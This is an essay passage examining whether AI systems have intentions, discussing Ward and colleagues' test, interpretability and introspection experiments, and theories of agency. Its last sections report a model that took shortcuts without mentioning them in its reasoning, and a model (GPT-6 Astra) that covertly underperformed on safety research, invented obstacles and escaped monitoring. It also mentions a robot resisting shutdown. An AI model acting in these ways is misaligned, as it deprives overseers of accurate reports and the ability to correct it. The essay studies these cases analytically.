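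A programmer can build a robot like Willie by writing its goals into it, but nobody writes goals into a language model this way, so a definition that takes an agent's goals as given is not much help in finding out what the model intends. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed a definition that an observer can test.

### Burning down the garage

Ward and colleagues define the intention *with which* an agent acts. This is Anscombe's second use of the word, but they cite her only for the lack of an agreed definition. On their account, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good for the agent had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. For example, Alice waters her plants with the intention of making them grow, because if they were certain to grow without water, she might as well stay indoors.

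In their main example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payment is worth 10 to him, the garage is worth 2, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage is then worth 8.

| What is guaranteed anyway | Burning the garage | Leaving it alone | Does Bob intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0 | |
| The insurance payment | 8 | 10 | Yes |
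| The loss of Alice's car | 8 | 0 | No |

In symbols, let π be the agent's actual policy, π̂ an alternative, and U the total value to the agent of what happens. The agent intends an outcome O if O belongs to some set of outcomes Y for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y_{\pi}}]$$

and no smaller set would do. The left side is the value that the agent can expect from its actual policy. The right side is what it could expect from the alternative if everything in Y still turned out as it would have under the actual policy. The requirement that no smaller set would do keeps Alice's car out. Guaranteeing the payment *and* the loss of the car would also make Bob leave the garage alone, but guaranteeing the payment is enough. The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which the agent intends the outcome, so that it does not intend something that would have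 happened by luck whatever it did.

The definition counts necessary means as intended, so a robot that resists being switched off because it has to fetch coffee intends to stay on. Ward and colleagues do not discuss Anscombe's cases, but their definition agrees with her 1957 verdict on the man who pumps poisoned water for his wages. He would still go to work if the household were going to be poisoned anyway, but could stay at home if his wages were guaranteed, so he intends to earn the wages and not to poison the household. The definition contradicts her 1982 verdict on the trapped caver. If he were certain to die but his body would still block the exit, the others would need the dynamite just as much, so by the definition they do not intend his death.

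Davidson's problem is harder for the definition. Suppose the man at the pump wants his wages and wants the party chiefs dead, and either desire would be enough to get him to work. Guaranteeing only one outcome would not keep him at home, but guaranteeing both would, so the definition implies that he intends both. Davidson thought that a person could have two such reasons and act on only one. We could get this result by leaving the man's hatred out of U, but we would first have to know that he was not acting on it.

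### Telling GPT-4 that the ambulance is coming

An observer usually can't inspect what a machine values, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of the definition. The observer guarantees an outcome whatever the agent does, and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent always makes the best choice, however its surroundings change, and departs from its usual policy only when it gains by doing so.

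They apply this test to a program that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put a coin directly in front of the program, it still went to the far right. So it had not intended to get the coin, although it had seemed to throughout training.

They also tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for help. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 had intended him to get help. In another conversation, its instructions were to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple".

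In another conversation, GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user named the explosive and added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, it may have known all along, and the new wording may have made it care more about avoiding harm.

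These are single conversations chosen as demonstrations, so they do not show how often the test works. The explosives case also shows a difficulty that applies to the test in general. An observer who changes one fact to find out what GPT-4 intended has to know how GPT-4 understood the situation before and after the change, so the result depends on the agent's perspective even though the test uses only behaviour.

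### Giving a system a score

Others have tried to measure how intentional a machine's behaviour is. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes two numbers for judging a system after it has caused harm. Suppose a driverless car hits a pedestrian. The chance of a collision would have been 10 per cent with the most careful driving possible and 90 per cent with the worst. The car's *agency* over the collision is the difference, 0.8. If its actual driving made the chance 70 per cent, three quarters of the way from the lowest figure to the highest, its *intention quotient* is 0.75. The investigator then varies the circumstances to see whether the pattern persists.

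A high quotient is evidence that the car intended to hit the pedestrian, but a car that was rushing someone to hospital might get the same score as one that was trying to run the pedestrian over. English judges had similar difficulty when they tried to separate intention from recklessness by how likely the defendant thought the harm was. Varying the circumstances could help, for example by moving the pedestrian to another street and seeing whether the car follows.

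Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, focus more on how closely people should supervise a system. They propose scoring its behaviour from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. The average puts the system on one of five levels, and higher levels call for closer supervision. In their hypothetical example, a program that drafts and revises contracts scores about 3.0, so a lawyer might have to approve its important clauses. They have not yet tested the scheme, and they warn that a system might behave differently when being scored.

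Chiappetta and Mahari cite Anscombe on volition, by which they mean starting things without being told to. She would not have made this a mark of intention, since a man who shops from his wife's list buys the butter as intentionally as if he had written the list himself. Averaging the five scores is also strange, because a system with no purpose and full marks for everything else would score 3.2, which puts it on the second-highest level. The score measures how much a system behaves like something with intentions, but it doesn't identify any intention the system has.

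Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, argue for examining a system's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They compare a language model's moves across a grid with the best possible moves, and examine how the model represents the grid internally.

### A rabbit at the end of the line

Researchers at Anthropic gave its model Claude a line of verse about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Claude added a line comparing his hunger to a starving rabbit's. The researchers found that a pattern of activity representing "rabbit" was present in the model before it wrote any of this line. The pattern made the line more likely to end in "rabbit" and also influenced the earlier words in the line.

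The philosopher Iwan Williams discusses this case and his paper on it in *#26 Iwan Williams*, an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast. He looks for five marks of an intention: it should direct behaviour rather than describe the world, it can concern the distant future, it can leave details open, it involves commitment, and it connects with other plans. Williams relies on Bratman for the last two.

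The "rabbit" pattern shows clear signs of planning, since the end of the line shaped its middle. It also seems to direct what Claude writes. Williams finds some of the same features in *function vectors*, patterns that make a model perform a type of task. When researchers took the pattern for "give the opposite" from one context and inserted it while a model was reading the word "common", the model produced "rare". But he notes that a pattern active while the model is still reading may only describe the text and not yet direct anything.

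Neither kind of pattern involves much commitment. At the end of the first line, patterns for "habit" and other rhymes were active alongside "rabbit", and all influenced what came next. If Claude wrote the next line ten times, it might end a few versions with another word. An intention, unlike a desire, would have settled which word to use. Williams concludes that language models have states that resemble intentions in some respects but not in others.

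This result is a problem for a simple method of classifying internal states, set out in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*. We list the typical features of beliefs, desires and intentions, and if a state has exactly one of these sets of features, we call it by that name. The "rabbit" pattern does not have all the features listed for an intention, so the method would not call it one.

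Later work suggests that models settle some things earlier than the rhymes indicate. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how widely language models spread probability over possible next words. Models that had gone through *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, were three to four times less uncertain when continuing their own replies than when continuing other text. Each of five models was also less uncertain when reading its own answers to a set of questions than when reading any of the others'. Given an open-ended request, these models had largely settled on a topic before the first word, and their uncertainty rose if the researchers began the reply on a different topic.

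Asvin G. and Lindsey call the settled topic a "cached intention". It is closer to a commitment than the competing rhymes are, but the rise in uncertainty shows only that the model had predicted something else. A committed agent would also try to return to its own topic.

An Anscombean could question the whole search, because Anscombe argued in section 19 that no accompanying feature makes an action intentional. But the "rabbit" pattern does more than accompany the line, since it helps to arrange the words as steps towards an end, which is the kind of order that Millgram took an intention to be. The experiment does not favour either Bratman's followers, who can say that the pattern causes this order, or Anscombe's, who can say that the intention lies in the order itself.

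### "Did you mean to say that?"

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can report on their own internal states. In one experiment, he asked a model to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind. He then replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Models usually said it was an accident.

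A model could work out that it hadn't intended to say "bread" just by rereading the conversation and noticing that the word doesn't fit. To test whether this was the explanation, Lindsey went back and inserted a pattern for "bread" into the model's internal activity before the point where the word appeared. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as its own and made up a story about why it had thought of bread. Inserting the pattern after the word did not have this effect. So the model seems to have answered partly by checking the word against a record of what it had been about to say. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, and weaker in many others.

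In another experiment, Lindsey told models that he might insert a "thought" and asked whether they detected one. Even with the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the thought in only about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, neither reported an inserted thought. They sometimes detected the insertion before they had written anything that could have given it away. But the results depended on how he worded the questions, and models never encounter inserted thoughts in ordinary use.

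In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the inserted-thought experiment with 821 concepts on two large models whose workings are public.

| Model | Noticed an inserted thought (best setting) | Named it correctly (best setting) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

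When Qwen noticed an inserted thought but named the wrong one, it said "apple" about three quarters of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can tell that something unusual has happened inside them but not what, and then make up the rest. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own choices. The reports of noticing also need careful interpretation, because with one setting 29 per cent of Qwen's coherent answers claimed that it felt as though it had hands. Its reports of inserted thoughts were more frequent than such false claims only in some parts of the network.

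Models' answers can also deny an inserted thought that their internal calculations registered, as *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes in open models. Lederman and Mahowald found the same in Qwen and Llama. Training can close much of this gap. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Rivera and Africa trained models to detect up to 95.5 per cent of insertions, without false alarms, and to name 71.2 per cent of concepts they had not seen in training.

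None of these experiments draws on Anscombe, but the one with "bread" bears on her question. The model's answer resembles non-observational knowledge in that it does not rest only on reading its own words. But the answer is about a past record and has to match it, as the detective's list has to match the shopping, whereas Anscombe's practical knowledge sets the standard for an action while the agent is doing it. A model that accepts "bread" as its own word is also wrong about who chose it. Its saying "I meant that" therefore does not make it true, just as saying so does not make it true for people.

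### Who can be asked "Why?"

Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency* (2025), apply Anscombe's account directly to artificial intelligence, beginning with the people who use it. In their example, a man drawing a robot lets an AI tool draw its arm. When someone asks why he shaded it that way, he can only say that this is how the tool did it. According to Zhang and Varshney, he has lost some of his practical knowledge, and so some of his agency.

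People also lose practical knowledge when they work with others. A sailor in a storm may not know why he is hauling a particular rope, but he can refer the question to the captain, who does. Zhang and Varshney argue that the man with the drawing cannot refer the question to his tool. The tool can produce explanations, but in their view it isn't conscious and cannot take part in giving and receiving reasons.

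Their description of the man is right but may exaggerate his loss. He is intentionally making a picture of a robot, though he is not intentionally shading its arm in that particular way. Anscombe's building director likewise knows what he is building without knowing how each of his workmen holds a hammer. The loss becomes serious when the man can no longer explain the picture as a whole.

Zhang and Varshney's argument about machines also needs more than Anscombe provides. She thought that a cat stalking a bird has an intention, even though the cat cannot give or receive reasons. So a machine's inability to do so would not show that it has no intentions. The argument has to rely on consciousness instead, which Anscombe's test does not mention.

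In *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), Wong separates two questions that philosophers usually treat as one: whether a piece of behaviour is an action, and whether the thing that produced it is an agent. Philosophers have rarely needed to ask whether healthy adults are agents, but with machines this question comes first. Wong describes a common view, based on Anscombe's question "Why?", that only human beings are genuine agents because only they can act for reasons. On this view, an agent must be able to answer "Why?" from its own point of view. Other researchers study a system's behaviour as a biologist would study an unfamiliar species, and ask whether they can make sense of it without treating the system as an agent.

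Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, defend machine agency by treating it as a matter of degree. They list seven capacities:

- representing the surroundings and one's own options
- having goals
- forming expectations about what each option is worth
- choosing between options
- planning and monitoring one's own progress
- learning when things turn out differently
- doing all this without outside control

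A sponge larva can swim towards light and find a place to settle, so it has a little agency. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room also has a little, and AI systems that write programs or drive cars have more. Chai and Railton accept that people still set most of these systems' final goals. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) support part of this case by arguing that language models satisfy key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation.

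Chai and Railton's list of seven capacities explains why it is useful to treat a driverless car as an agent, and a critic could accept that the car has all seven while denying that it knows what it is doing. Critics who think such knowledge is essential to acting intentionally would say the list omits the most important condition. But that requirement is controversial even for people, as the woman at the dark pump shows, so a critic cannot simply assume it for machines. The critic would do better to ask whether a machine's account of what it is doing has any connection with what it does. Two findings from the autumn of 2026 bear on this question.

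### Shortcuts without a mention

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out what the model is trying to do. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

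Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. If a model writes about a shortcut, that is good evidence that it recognized the shortcut, but after training that penalizes such writing, the lack of any mention is very poor evidence that it took none. The figures do not show that the model was hiding anything *in order to* avoid the penalty, because training could have removed the words without giving it that aim. Similarly, a child who is punished for talking about stealing biscuits may learn to steal them secretly, or may just lose the habit of talking about them.

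The other finding comes from *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), in which OpenAI reports that staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI also compared Astra's work on matched programming tasks. The model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the task was presented as research on making AI safer, and about 16 per cent when it was presented as research on making AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference. Astra did not say that it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed it.

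Because the tasks were matched, the difference in results shows that the way OpenAI presented them affected the work, but it does not show what the model was aiming at. The tutor's colleagues could make a similar comparison between his marks for students he liked and students he didn't. Ward and colleagues' test suggests a further experiment, in which the model is told that the safety project will fail whatever the model does. If it then worked normally, this would be some evidence that it had been trying to make the project fail. The new information might affect the model in other ways, though, as naming the explosive did with GPT-4.

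We can check the model's stated reasons in the same ways as those of the man at the pump. An obstacle that doesn't exist cannot have stopped the model, although a mistaken belief in one could have. If the model had simply been mistaken, we would expect it to make such mistakes about equally often in both kinds of research. OpenAI also found that the drop in performance was associated with the model's ethical doubts. For many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, it thought that an open refusal would arguably have been right. An agent that does poor work because of its doubts and blames an obstacle is concealing its reason. But an association is not enough to show that the model did this.

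Researchers could look inside the model for a pattern that represents such doubts when it drops a working solution, then suppress the pattern and see whether the model keeps the solution. That would show whether the doubts caused the poor work, which is what Davidson would want to know. Anscombe would want to know whether the model dropped the solution *in order to* hold the research back, so the researchers would also need to find that the drop in quality served that end, as the words before "rabbit" served the rhyme. The gap grew during *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards a model for its results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. OpenAI therefore knows that Astra did worse work on some safety research and did not say so, but does not yet know whether Astra intended to.
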